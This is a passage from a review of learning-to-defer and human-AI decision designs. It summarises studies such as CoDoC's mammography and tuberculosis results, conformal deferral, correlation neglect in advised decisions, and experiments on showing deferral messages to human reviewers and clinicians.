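The advantage was smaller with images. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, the simulated expert was perfect on some classes and guessed on the rest. Joint training beat separate training by about 1 point on average. With only 2,000 training images, it reached 70.1%, compared with 62.3% for separate training. Mozannar and Sontag attribute this to training one network instead of two. In the same setup, the model trained with the loss from Madras and colleagues learned never to defer.

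On a set of tweets labelled for hate speech and offensive language, joint and separate training were about equally accurate with all three simulated experts. In the same experiment, deferral sometimes made errors more uneven between groups. The classifier's false-positive rate was 0.226 higher on tweets in African-American English than on other tweets, while one of the simulated experts had a gap of 0.03. Combining the two with the separately trained rule produced a gap of 0.449.

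### Repairs to the method

Later researchers changed the loss, the order of training and the method of searching for a deferral rule. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* reviews this work.

A designer who wants to account for the human's time, or to choose among several humans, needs a calibrated estimate of H. By the formulas above, H equals q(defer) / (1 − q(defer)), but a trained network can give "defer" an output of 0.6, which would imply a probability of 1.5. Verma and Nalisnick (2022) used a one-vs-all loss instead of a single competition among outputs. It trains a separate yes-or-no classifier for each class and another for whether the human will be right. According to the review, this loss is consistent and its estimates of the human's accuracy are calibrated.

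Hospitals also often buy finished models that they can't retrain. Mao and colleagues (2023) train the model first in the usual way and then fit only the deferral rule, with losses designed for that second stage. The model can still answer every case, but it can't specialize in the cases that the human finds hard.

Consistency also guarantees little for simple models, because it assumes that the model can represent the best rule. A more useful property for them is that minimizing the loss finds a classifier and rule that make almost no team errors whenever some pair in the chosen family would make none. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) proposed a surrogate loss with this property. It also gave exact algorithms, which search directly for the pair with the fewest team errors on the training data. The paper proved that the problem is computationally hard even for linear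 models, so exact search is practical only for small problems.

Two other changes affect what information the method uses. Wei, Cao and Feng (2024) dropped the assumption that human and model errors are independent and built the dependence into the loss. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) added a measure of diagnostic uncertainty. In diagnosing fluid around the lungs from chest X-rays, this version deferred 36% of patients, compared with 69% for the ordinary method. Both scored 0.96 on F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms.

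### CoDoC: learning which scores to defer

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) applied the comparison rule to medical models that a hospital can't alter. For each past case, the paper's system, CoDoC, needs the model's score, the clinician's decision, and the true diagnosis from a biopsy or laboratory test. *Nature Medicine* published a version of this preprint in July 2023.

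CoDoC groups past cases by whether the patient had the disease and whether the clinician thought so, then estimates the distribution of the model's scores in each of the four groups. It uses these distributions to calculate how much better or worse the clinician does than the model at each score. It then defers to the clinician on cases with scores in the ranges where the clinician does better. A setting determines how much weight missed disease has relative to false alarms.

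The distributions are smoothed curves, which helps when there are few past cases. Many pairs of thresholds then give the same accuracy on those cases, and a plain search has no good way to choose among them. CoDoC and threshold search gave nearly identical results on large datasets, but CoDoC did better on a US mammography dataset with only 26 cancers available for fitting the rule.

The main mammography test used scans from 25,856 women in the UK, 414 of whom had a cancer confirmed within 39 months. In the UK, two readers examine each mammogram, and a third may settle a disagreement. CoDoC can defer to the first reader alone or to the full double-reading process. In the table below, sensitivity is the share of cancers detected, and specificity is the share of healthy women correctly cleared.

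| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| CoDoC with first reader, set for sensitivity | 72.6% | 91.8% |
| CoDoC with first reader, set for specificity | 64.4% | 96.5% |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

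The last row is the most persuasive. Compared with double reading, that setting would find about 3 more cancers in this group and give about 200 fewer false alarms, while human reads would fall from 2.1 per case to 0.7. The sensitivity setting would find about 14 more cancers but give about 250 more false alarms. Dvijotham and colleagues call its specificity "non-inferior" because they allow a margin of 5 percentage points. Team accuracy counts all errors equally, so it is lower for the sensitivity setting than for double reading, though a screening programme might still prefer that setting.

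In the US dataset with few cancers, which came with another developer's model, CoDoC matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7%, raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9%, and cut human reads by 53%. The test half contained only about 30 cancers, so detecting one more or one fewer would change sensitivity by about 3 points.

The tuberculosis evaluation used chest X-rays from 23,954 people at three screening centres in Dhaka, half for fitting the rule and half for testing it. The X-ray result determines who gets a laboratory test of their sputum. Radiologists alone had a sensitivity of 89.4% and a specificity of 62.4%. Dvijotham and colleagues combined the radiologists' decisions with each of five commercial systems.

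| System | Sensitivity, model alone | Sensitivity, CoDoC | Specificity, model alone | Specificity, CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9% | 90.5% | 65.6% | 68.3% |
| 2 | 89.5% | 89.3% | 62.5% | 64.2% |
| 3 | 89.7% | 89.2% | 62.7% | 67.7% |
| 4 | 91.9% | 90.6% | 67.9% | 70.8% |
| 5 | 92.8% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 71.7% |

For the first three systems, CoDoC raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 points with little loss of sensitivity, and a radiologist read between a quarter and a third of the X-rays. For systems 4 and 5, specificity also rose, but with a larger fall in sensitivity. Raising a model's threshold for calling an X-ray suspicious can have much the same effect without deferral, so the preprint does not describe these results as improvements.

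Dvijotham and colleagues then checked whether a better rule could have helped systems 4 and 5. They let CoDoC defer up to ten separate ranges of scores and fitted those ranges directly on the test cases. This isn't a fair test of accuracy, but it gives an upper limit for any rule based on the score. The limit was very close to the accuracy of the model alone. Both systems were much more accurate than the radiologists, and deferring would have helped at almost no score. In the preprint's summary, they write that "no deferral strategy" could have brought a significant improvement, but they tested only strategies that use the model's score. A rule that also examined the X-ray might find cases that the radiologists read better.

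*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a similar system for grading liver scarring. The radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, and the model was better at diagnosing early scarring. The combined system reduced the number of radiologist assessments by 74% to 92%.

CoDoC's evidence is stronger than that of the earlier experiments in one respect, because its human decisions came from clinicians rather than programs. But the clinicians made those decisions before CoDoC existed, so the results are retrospective simulations. Google DeepMind (2023) described the work as set in a "hypothetical medical setting". Only live tests can determine whether clinicians would do as well on cases that CoDoC defers to them.

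### The human decisions that training requires

Learning to defer is hard to use in practice because few organizations have the data for it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with online payment fraud, where a model handles most purchases and analysts have time to review perhaps 5%. Learning to defer requires the analysts' decisions on all the training cases, including purchases they would never normally see.

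Mozannar and Sontag had suggested training a model on the cases a human has labelled to predict where the human errs, then using its predictions for the cases without human labels. They tried this on CIFAR-10 with human labels for 5,000 images and none for another 50,000. They simulated the expert by drawing answers from stored crowdworker labels. Team accuracy was 96.3%, compared with 95.1% for separate training and 95.2% for the expert alone.

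That subset was random, however. Leitão and colleagues point out that fraud analysts review the purchases on which the model is least confident, so their accuracy on those is a poor guide to how they would do on the others. For the same reason, a system that has learned to defer is hard to update from its own results, because it collects no human decisions on the cases it keeps. The right answer may also be unknown, since nobody finds out whether a purchase that an analyst declined was fraudulent.

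CoDoC requires less data because it learns from a single score instead of the whole image, but it still needs human decisions across the full range of scores. The UK dataset had these because readers had examined every mammogram. A clinic that already lets a model decide its high-confidence cases would lack human decisions at those scores.

Leitão and colleagues also object to training the classifier and the deferral rule together. A classifier that specializes in the cases it keeps is of little use on the cases it defers, so analysts can't use it for advice on those cases or leave them to it when they are away. They recommend fitting the rule to a classifier that has already been trained, as Mao and colleagues later did. This avoids the problem but loses the gain from specialization that Mozannar and Sontag found for simple models and small datasets.

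### Several experts and new ones

The data problem is worse with a team of analysts. Early methods for several experts needed every expert's decision on every training case. If each of ten analysts has to review every deferred purchase, the team can handle only a tenth as many purchases as it could if one analyst reviewed each. Analysts also join and leave the team, and a rule fitted to one analyst's weaknesses may be wrong for the next.

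How much the individual matters depends on the task. CoDoC learned from the pooled decisions of many UK readers. When Dvijotham and colleagues tested it on readers whose decisions it had not learned from, it improved sensitivity, specificity or both for each reader, with average gains of 5.4 points in sensitivity and 0.9 in specificity. So for screening mammograms, a rule based on what readers generally find hard seems to work for new readers. Madras and colleagues had expected this and suggested training on decisions sampled from many people.

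Where experts differ more, the deferral rule needs information about the individual expert. L2D-Pop (Tailor and colleagues, 2024) trains on a population of experts and adapts to a new one from a small set of that expert's answers. EA-L2D (Strong and colleagues, 2025) also uses a small set of answers to build an explicit statistical description of the expert's strengths. Probabilistic L2D (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2025) fits a rule when many human decisions are missing and lets the designer control each expert's share of the work.

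Pitawela, Carneiro and Chen (2026), in *L2CU*, criticize L2D-Pop for assuming that each expert used in training has labelled every training case. Their method groups past annotators by the mistakes they tend to make, such as labelling horses as deer. A new user labels a small set of images with known answers, and the method matches the user to the nearest group. The user then answers every case and a model trained for that group corrects the answers, so this isn't a deferral method. The same matching could in principle be used in a deferral rule to predict a new user's likely mistakes.

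The theory of deferring to teams of experts is still developing. Montreuil extends learning to defer so that a case can go to several of the best-suited experts at once. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) deals with limits on the cost of consulting experts. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) examines the choice of loss function, and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) covers experts who change over time.

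### Deferral without training

*No Need for Learning to Defer?* proposes a method of deferral that doesn't require a trained deferral rule. The method uses conformal prediction, which replaces a model's single answer with a set of plausible answers. The set contains the right answer at a rate the designer chooses, such as 95%, provided that new cases resemble the ones used for calibration.

1. Take a finished model and a set of cases with known answers. Use them to find how plausible a label must look to enter the set.
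2. For a new case, form the set. If it contains exactly one label, the model's answer stands.
3. If it contains several, examine each expert's past answers. Keep those where the right label and the expert's answer are both in the set, and calculate the share that were correct.
4. Send the case to the expert with the highest share.

For example, if the set for an image is "cat or dog", the image goes to the person who has been best at telling cats from dogs, even if that person does badly with ships and aeroplanes. The designer can add someone to the team without retraining anything, using only a record of that person's past answers.

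Bary, Macq and Petit tested their method on two collections of stored labels. On CIFAR-10 images, the average annotator was right 94.9% of the time, and the three models were right between 92.4% and 94.1% of the time. The best combination reached 99.6%, higher than either the model alone or the most accurate annotator available for each image. The method also spread the work, so that there were up to 11 times fewer questions per consulted annotator than when the most accurate annotators took every deferred image.

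These figures favour the method in several ways. Each image had about 50 annotators to choose from, which a clinic with one or two graders can't match. The main experiment drew its records of each annotator's strengths from the whole dataset except the image in question. The published accuracies are also for the set size that turned out best, whereas a clinic would have to choose the size in advance. On the second collection, ImageNet16-H, the combination reached 99.4%, but the humans had labelled images distorted by noise while the models saw clean ones. That result is therefore weak evidence of how people and models would divide the same images.

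The method also uses the comparison only to choose among experts. It decides whether to defer based on the model's uncertainty, as a confidence threshold does. Even if the clinic's only grader is worse than the model on cataract photographs, the method will send the grader any that the model can't narrow down to one answer.

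## The arguments for a human on every case and for no human at all

Every deferral rule described so far gives each case to one decider. The clinic could instead have its grader decide all 1,000 photographs with the model's output on the screen, or let the model decide them all. Those who favor a human on every case point to what a person could do with the model's advice, while those who favor the model alone point to what people tend to do with it.

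### A human on every case

Suppose the grader weighs evidence correctly, which requires knowing how reliable the model is, how reliable their own judgement is, and how often both are wrong on the same case. Such a grader could always copy the model's answer or always ignore it, so a grader with the model's advice is at least as accurate on average as either the model or the grader alone. If the screen shows whatever the deferral rule uses, a routing design can't do better either, because the grader could copy the model's answer on the photographs the rule wouldn't defer and ignore it on the others.

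Private information raises accuracy whenever it changes the best answer. If a calibrated model gives each of 100 photographs a 60% probability of disease, answering "disease" every time gets 60 right. The grader also knows which 30 of these patients had a normal eye examination last month. If only 5 of those 30 have the disease, the grader gets 25 + 55 = 80 right by answering "no disease" for them and "disease" for the other 70.

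Two weak pieces of evidence can also add up to a strong one. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects 1 patient in 1,000. A doctor and a model each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy, and their errors are unrelated. When only one flag is known, the patient has a 6.5% chance of being sick, so anyone deciding from that flag alone would make the fewest errors by clearing everyone. Among a million patients, about 590 would have both flags, and 490 of those, or 83.1%, would be sick. Routing could match this result only if the doctor knew that the model had flagged the deferred case.

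The argument for a human on every case depends on people having information that the model lacks. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found field evidence of this at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call screeners decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. From August 2016 they saw a risk score from 1 to 20, computed from administrative records. Cases with the highest predicted risk of a child's removal from home carried a "mandatory" label, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate one. A technical fault set some of the tool's inputs to zero, so some of the displayed scores were wrong. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions.

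Screeners investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those labelled by mistake. They were also good at noticing when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. More than half of the underestimated cases they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others, so the extra investigations were generally worthwhile.

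But these errors may have been unusually easy to catch. The screeners could open the same records that the tool had misread, they had heard the call, and they had learned the job before the score existed. When a model makes an ordinary mistake on correct inputs, there are fewer signs that something is wrong. The study was also retrospective, and it judged the displayed scores mainly against the tool's own corrected scores. It shows that people can override a faulty tool, but not that they would improve on one that worked properly.

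#### Advising only when it helps

A designer can also show advice selectively, taking into account what the person already thinks. In Noti and Chen (2022), *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, 1,096 online participants each assessed 50 criminal defendants, estimating the chance that each defendant would break the terms of release before trial. Under the selective design, participants first gave their own estimate. A policy trained on earlier participants' estimates then compared it with an algorithm's, and participants saw the algorithm's estimate only if the policy predicted that it would be closer to the truth than theirs.

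The experiment used two scores. The linear score is 1 minus the gap between the estimate and the outcome (0 or 1), and the quadratic score is 1 minus the square of that gap.

| Who makes the estimate | Quadratic score | Linear score |
|---|---|---|
| People without advice | 0.719 | 0.560 |
| People with advice on every case | 0.770 | 0.578 |
| People with advice when the policy expects it to help | 0.781 | 0.622 |
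| Algorithm alone | about 0.80 | about 0.60 |
| People with advice exactly when the algorithm is closer | 0.825 | 0.653 |

Rationed advice beat constant advice on both scores, although the policy showed the algorithm's estimate in only 37% of cases. People with rationed advice beat the algorithm on the linear score but not on the quadratic one. The quadratic score is the better guide, because the linear score rewards exaggeration. Someone who believes the risk is 30% gets the best expected linear score by answering 0%. The last row is an upper limit, because choosing its cases requires knowing the outcomes.

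Participants who saw advice on every case also almost stopped giving estimates of zero, which the algorithm never gave. Without advice, people estimated zero 10.5% of the time and were more accurate than usual when they did. Showing people a model's output on every case may therefore weaken the independent judgement that makes them worth consulting. The participants were not judges, though, and Noti and Chen caution that experts may respond differently.

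#### Training the model for its user

If people disregard a model when it is unsure, its accuracy on those cases doesn't help the team. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2021), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, therefore trained models to maximize the value of the team's decisions instead of the models' own accuracy. They assumed that a person either accepts the model's answer or solves the case unaided, whichever has the higher expected value. For example, a person who is always right accepts the model's answer when its confidence is at least 75% if a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −1 and the effort of solving a case subtracts 0.5. The training trades accuracy below that threshold for more correct answers above it.

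The training usually raised expected value, which depends on the probability that the model gives to the right answer. But the value calculated from actual right and wrong answers fell on all four real datasets with both types of model. On a hospital mortality dataset, for example, the simpler type of model's expected value rose from 0.694 to 0.760, while its value from actual answers fell from 0.800 to 0.765. No people took part, so the idea has a clear rationale but little evidence in its favour.

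Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, also considered trust. They assume that people follow their own judgement when they feel sure and, when unsure, are more likely to follow a model that has agreed with them on the cases where they felt sure. A model that specializes in correcting people's weaknesses may disagree with them more elsewhere, and they may then ignore it when they need it. The paper proposes training two models, one to match people's answers where they are confident and the other to give the right answers where they are not. The person sees the answer of whichever model is more confident.

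On images of everyday objects and dog breeds, a team using this adaptive ensemble was 75.1% accurate, compared with 69.1% for a team using a standard model and 65.1% for people alone. But the experiment simulated the human decisions from a pilot study. The ensemble alone scored 82.6%, so the team would have scored 7.5 points higher if the simulated people had always copied it, even though the researchers had stopped training the models early to leave room for a human contribution.

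Institutions may keep a person on every case for reasons besides accuracy. The law may forbid fully automated decisions, as Bansal and colleagues point out, citing the EU's data protection regulation. An institution may also want a person to be accountable for each outcome.

### No human at all

The copying argument is about what people could do with advice, but they often don't copy it. Noti and Chen's participants scored 0.77 with advice on every case, though they could have matched the algorithm's 0.80 by copying it. In four of seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed, clinicians with advice were less accurate than the model alone. In the other three, clinicians with advice were more accurate than either the model or the clinicians alone, but the clinicians alone were already slightly more accurate than the model.

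Amin, Bennouna and colleagues show how this can happen even to a person who knows exactly how reliable the model is. Suppose the grader sees a small haemorrhage in a photograph and leans towards "disease". The model also gives the photograph a high score, which may rest largely on the same haemorrhage. A grader who treats the score as independent evidence then counts the haemorrhage twice, an error called correlation neglect.

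#### Double-counting in numbers

In the framework, the person and the model estimate an unknown quantity, such as the severity of a disease, from a common pool of equally informative clues. Each of them averages the clues they have. Overlap is the share of the model's clues that the person already has. Information is measured as precision, which is 1 divided by the variance, so it grows in proportion to the number of clues. The error is the average squared distance from the truth:

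error of the person alone = 1 / (background + person's information)

error of the model alone = 1 / (background + model's information)

error of the advised person with correlation neglect = 1 / total + 2 × overlap × model's information / total²

"Background" is what everyone knows before seeing the case, and "total" is the sum of the three kinds of information. The last term is the penalty for overlap, which is zero if the model and the person share no clues, because treating them as independent is then correct.

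Suppose the person has 10 clues that together contain 1 unit of information, and the background also contains 1 unit. The person already has half of the model's clues.

| Model's clues | Shared clues | Person alone | Model alone | Advised person, with correlation neglect | Advised person, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0.473 | 0.459 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.444 | 0.429 |
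| 16 | 8 | 0.500 | 0.385 | 0.401 | 0.375 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.375 | 0.333 |

With 16 clues, the model has 1.6 units of information and the total is 3.6. The advised person's error is therefore 1/3.6 + 2 × 0.5 × 1.6/3.6² = 0.278 + 0.123 = 0.401. That is better than the person's 0.500 alone, but worse than the model's 0.385. The person gives their own evidence an effective weight of 0.50 instead of the correct 0.375, because that evidence enters once directly and again through the model's answer.

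#### The automation threshold

Proposition 5 of the paper generalizes the pattern in the table. For a person with correlation neglect, there is a level of model ability beyond which the model alone beats both the unaided person and the advised person. Setting the advised person's error equal to the model's gives the level at which the model overtakes the advised person. With the background and the person's information both equal to 1, and λ standing for the overlap, the threshold is

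model's information = [1 − 2λ + √(1 + 12λ + 4λ²)] / 4λ

At an overlap of 50%, this ratio is 1.41, or about 14 clues against the person's 10. At 25% the model needs about 26 clues, and at 5% about 108. Once the overlap reaches 75%, the advised person is never the best option, and the model should take over as soon as it has more information than the person. So how soon automation becomes the best choice depends heavily on how much of the model's evidence the person already has.

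When the overlap is above one half, a model with too little information makes the person it advises less accurate than they would be alone. In the example, at an overlap of 70%, this happens with any model that has fewer than 8 clues. The clinic would then do better to hide the model's output until it had a stronger model.

Amin and colleagues also argue that better models alone won't solve the problem. If a model improves by using more clues from the same kinds of source, such as medical records, it gains familiar and unfamiliar clues in roughly constant proportions. The overlap then stays about the same while the model's information grows towards the threshold. A new kind of source, such as a new sensor, could change the overlap.

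#### Why a person without the error never loses to the model

The same paper finds that automation is never optimal for a person who weighs the evidence correctly. Such a person knows how much of the model's answer repeats their own clues, so they can add only what is new and have at least as much information as the model's answer contains. The error in the last column of the table is therefore never higher than the model's own. With 20 clues, the model has all 10 of the person's clues, so the person can only match it.

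In this framework, the case for automation therefore depends entirely on how people use advice. Training people to recognize repeated evidence, or designing a screen that separates new evidence from old, would raise the threshold. Amin and colleagues also suggest training models to predict what people miss.

The framework is limited as a guide to team accuracy because it measures squared error instead of counting right answers, and because it assumes that people keep making the same mistake without learning from it. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Bennouna, 2026) extends it to yes-or-no decisions and to people who trust the model too little. Too little trust can partly cancel double-counting, because a person who discounts the model's answer also discounts the shared evidence in it.

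Bennouna estimated both errors on ChatBench, a dataset of people answering questions with a chatbot's help. Assistance raised accuracy by 21 points, but people gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, letting the model answer alone was best. Correcting people's trust would have recovered about 2.6 points. So people advised by a model can do worse than the model alone even when their main error is too little trust rather than double-counting.

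#### The model alone against routing

None of this rules out routing. The threshold compares the model with people who see its answer, but a grader who decides deferred photographs without seeing the model's output can't double-count anything. The framework also assumes that the person's ability and the model's ability are each constant across cases, whereas routing gains from differences between cases. Rejecting routing would require showing that people are no better than the model on any group of cases that a deferral rule can pick out. Dvijotham and colleagues came close to showing this for two of their five tuberculosis systems, at least for rules based on the model's score.

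Where that holds, each deferral takes a person's time without improving accuracy on average. If the clinic uses the model alone, it can also measure the model's accuracy on labelled photographs beforehand, without guessing how graders will react to advice or to a stream of hard cases. New kinds of photograph could still lower that accuracy, as they could in the other designs.

### The facts that divide the designs

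The choice among the three designs depends partly on how well people do on deferred cases. In the clinic example, routing is more accurate than the model alone only if the grader still gets more than 130 of the 200 deferred photographs right when the model handles the rest.

The model's advice has to improve on what the grader would decide without it, whether the grader sees every photograph or only the deferred ones. The model is often least reliable on the deferred photographs.

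Both designs with a human also depend on people knowing something the model doesn't. The call screeners had the phone call and the correct records, while a grader who sees only the photograph may have little information beyond what the model uses. If the grader has nothing to add, a grader who uses the model's advice perfectly can only match the model, and no deferral rule will find cases that the grader decides better.

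## Whether people decide deferred cases as well as they did before

A retrospective simulation credits the team with answers that people gave before any model deferred to them. Once a deferral rule is in use, a person may know that a model has passed on the case. The cases also change, because the model keeps the easy ones. Either change could make the person more or less accurate, and the effect on the team depends on the deferral rate:

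change in team accuracy = deferral rate × change in human accuracy on deferred cases

In the clinic example, where the model defers 20% of photographs, a 5-point fall in the grader's accuracy on those photographs would halve the team's 2-point advantage over the model alone.

### Telling people that the model deferred

Bondi and colleagues tested the effect of the message on the Serengeti camera images. When they set the range of scores for which the system defers, they removed many of the blank images from the tuning data and weighted accuracy on blank and animal images equally. They expected about 100,000 images a month, of which people would review about 1,000. That review would take at most three hours, compared with about 300 hours to label every image.

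On a test set of about 150,000 images, the system deferred 1,297, and 603 of those contained an animal. The model was right on 97.8% of the images it kept and on 57.7% of those it deferred, which is little better than guessing.

The researchers then recruited 198 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. After some training, including ten practice images with the model's help, each person judged 80 deferred images, 20 with each of four messages. The researchers rotated the images among the messages so that differences in image difficulty would not favor any one message. They did not tell participants that the model had deferred all 80 images.

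| Message shown with the image | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The model deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | about 56.5% |
| The model deferred, and its prediction | about 59% |

The two approximate figures follow from averages in the paper. Telling people only that the model had deferred raised their accuracy by 3.5 percentage points over no message, a statistically significant difference. Across all four conditions, accuracy averaged 60.4% with the deferral status and 57.4% without it. Showing the model's prediction lowered average accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%. Both differences in average accuracy were also significant.

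Bondi and colleagues suggest that people concentrate harder when they learn that the model deferred, because they expect a difficult image. They did not test this explanation, and they recommend that later studies record how long people take.

The no-message condition differs from the conditions under which people produce stored labels, because these participants already knew about the model and saw only hard images. The experiment therefore measures the effect of the message, but not how accurate the same people would have been if they had seen these images among many easy ones.

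In this system, the message hardly affects team accuracy. The system deferred about 0.9% of images, so a 3.5-point improvement in human accuracy raises team accuracy by 0.009 × 3.5, or about 0.03 points. That is about 45 more images right out of 150,000. In the clinic, which defers 20% of its photographs, the same improvement would add 0.7 points, about a third of the gain from deferral.

### Why wrong predictions did more harm than right ones did good

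The 80 images were split equally among animals the model had found, animals it had missed, blank images it had recognized and blank images it had mistaken for animals. The model was therefore right on half of them by design, which let the researchers measure separately how right and wrong predictions affected people.

| | Images the model had right | Images the model had wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' accuracy without the prediction | 66.3% | 50.5% |
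| Change when the message was the prediction alone | +5.1 points | −8.7 points |

Images that were hard for participants tended to be hard for the model too. Participants' answers were already right about two thirds of the time when the model was right, and about half the time when it was wrong. A right prediction could therefore correct only the remaining third of answers, while a wrong one could lead participants to change the half they had right.

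Seeing a correct prediction led participants to change about 15% of the answers that would otherwise have disagreed with the model (5.1 out of 33.7). Seeing a wrong one led them to change about 17% (8.7 out of 50.5). These similar rates suggest that participants could not tell when the model was wrong. Wrong predictions did more harm than correct ones did good because there were more disagreeing answers to change. Showing the prediction also raised agreement with the model more when participants had low confidence (11.6 points) than when they had high confidence (4.5 points).

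Whether showing the prediction helps depends on how often the model is right. If the changes in the table hold for all deferred images, showing it helps once the model is right on more than about 63% of them, because at that rate the gain (0.63 × 5.1 points) about equals the loss (0.37 × 8.7 points). The model was right on 57.7% of the deferred images, so showing the prediction alone would lower human accuracy by about 0.7 points on the full deferred set, compared with 1.8 points in the experiment. Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment also tests whether to show the model's output, but with probabilities instead of yes-or-no predictions.

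The balance also exaggerates people's advantage over the model. Participants were 61.9% accurate and the model 50%, but the model does better than 50% on the images that the system really defers. Reweighting the table to the real mix gives participants an accuracy of about 59.6% without a message, only 2 points above the model. The volunteers who normally label these images have more practice than the participants and may do better.

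Bondi and colleagues also gave the survey to two experts who work with the Serengeti images. Both were more accurate when they knew the model had deferred, although the four messages affected them somewhat differently than they affected the other participants. Two people are too few to establish anything about experts, and Bondi and colleagues doubt that their specific results will hold for other datasets or levels of expertise.

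### Hiding unreliable scores from clinicians

Jabbour and colleagues tested clinicians in a selective advice design, using written descriptions of 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure. Each description included a medical history, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's records to determine which of three possible causes were present. A patient could have one, several or none.

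Each of the 259 clinicians diagnosed and treated nine of these patients in an online survey, the first three without a model. The researchers then introduced a model that scored each cause from 0 to 100, and randomly assigned the clinicians to two groups. One group of 125 saw every score. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the unreliable scores. To continue, these 134 had to confirm that a deferral was not evidence for or against the condition and that they should judge it themselves.

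The researchers used the known diagnoses to identify the unreliable scores, which a hospital could not do for new patients. They hid every wrong prediction and enough correct ones to make up 11% of the hidden scores. This separates the clinicians' response from the quality of the deferral rule, but a real rule would hide many more correct predictions. In the Serengeti system, more than half of the predictions on deferred images were correct.

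The next table covers only the conditions for which the model's score was unreliable. Missed diagnoses and treatments are given as shares of the conditions that were present, and false diagnoses and unneeded treatments as shares of those that were absent. An asterisk marks a significant difference from the clinicians' results without the model.

| | No model | Unreliable scores shown | Unreliable scores hidden |
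|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnoses | 66% | 56%* | 64% |
| Missed diagnoses | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| False diagnoses | 27% | 43%* | 21% |
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50%* | 55% |
| Missed treatments | 31% | 41%* | 42%* |
| Unneeded treatments | 40% | 55%* | 41% |

The diagnosis figures come from the first version of the paper and the treatment figures from a 2026 revision. In all three conditions, treatment accuracy is 2 or 3 points lower in the revision than in the first version, but the pattern across conditions is the same.

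Showing unreliable scores lowered diagnostic accuracy by 10 percentage points, which is the automation bias that selective advice is supposed to prevent. Hiding them brought accuracy back to 64%, close to the 66% without a model. Diagnostic accuracy was the preregistered main outcome, and on that measure the usual assumption in retrospective simulations, that people decide deferred cases as well as they did before, looks roughly right. However, the study was designed to detect a fall of about 10 points, so it could easily miss a smaller one.

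The treatment decisions are more concerning. Hiding the scores brought unneeded treatments back to their original level, but clinicians still left 42 of every 100 conditions that needed treatment untreated when the model deferred, compared with 31 when there was no model. Missed diagnoses also rose, but not significantly. Jabbour and colleagues point out that in respiratory failure, withholding a needed treatment may do more harm than giving an unneeded one. If so, accuracy understates the harm from this change.

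Hiding the unreliable scores still looks better than showing them. Treatment accuracy was 5 points higher with the scores hidden, with almost the same share of missed treatments and far fewer unneeded ones. In both groups, the reliable scores raised diagnostic accuracy on the other conditions from 80% to 85% or 86%. But the significance tests compare each group only with the results without a model, not with the other group.

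The order of the patients is another weakness. Every clinician treated the three patients without a model first. For those patients, both groups missed treatments about equally often, at 41% and 42%. Something that affected decisions about all the later patients, such as tiredness or having a model on the screen, might explain part of the rise. A third group that treated all nine patients without a model would have helped to rule this out.

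#### Possible explanations

Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations for the missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken a deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed that a deferral did not mean this. They may also have shown availability bias, the tendency to judge something more likely when it comes to mind easily. If the screen shows a high score for pneumonia and no score for heart failure, pneumonia is the easier diagnosis to think of.

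Experience with decision support tools may help. Missed treatments were 13 percentage points more common under deferral than without a model among the 181 clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice, compared with 2 points among the 78 who had. The researchers did not test this difference for significance because the study was too small to compare subgroups. The clinicians who had used one were also older, more often male, and more often physicians rather than nurse practitioners or physician assistants. Medical training alone seems unlikely to explain the difference, since missed treatments rose about as much among physicians (11 points) as among the others (10 points).

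### Why the two results differ

A deferral message made people more accurate in one experiment, but clinicians who saw such a message in the other missed more treatments. These results do not contradict each other because the experiments compared different things.

Bondi and colleagues compared deferred images with and without the message, among people who already knew about the model. Jabbour and colleagues compared clinicians who saw the message with clinicians who had not yet heard of any model. The result from Jabbour and colleagues therefore includes every effect of introducing the model, and it is closer to the question that a simulation raises.

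Clinicians also had more room to misunderstand a deferral than Serengeti participants did. A Serengeti participant had one question to answer and could hardly take a deferral to mean anything except that the image was hard. A clinician had three questions and could compare the deferred condition with the ones that had scores. Both explanations from Jabbour and colleagues depend on this comparison. It would also explain why clinicians missed more conditions but did not give more unneeded treatments.

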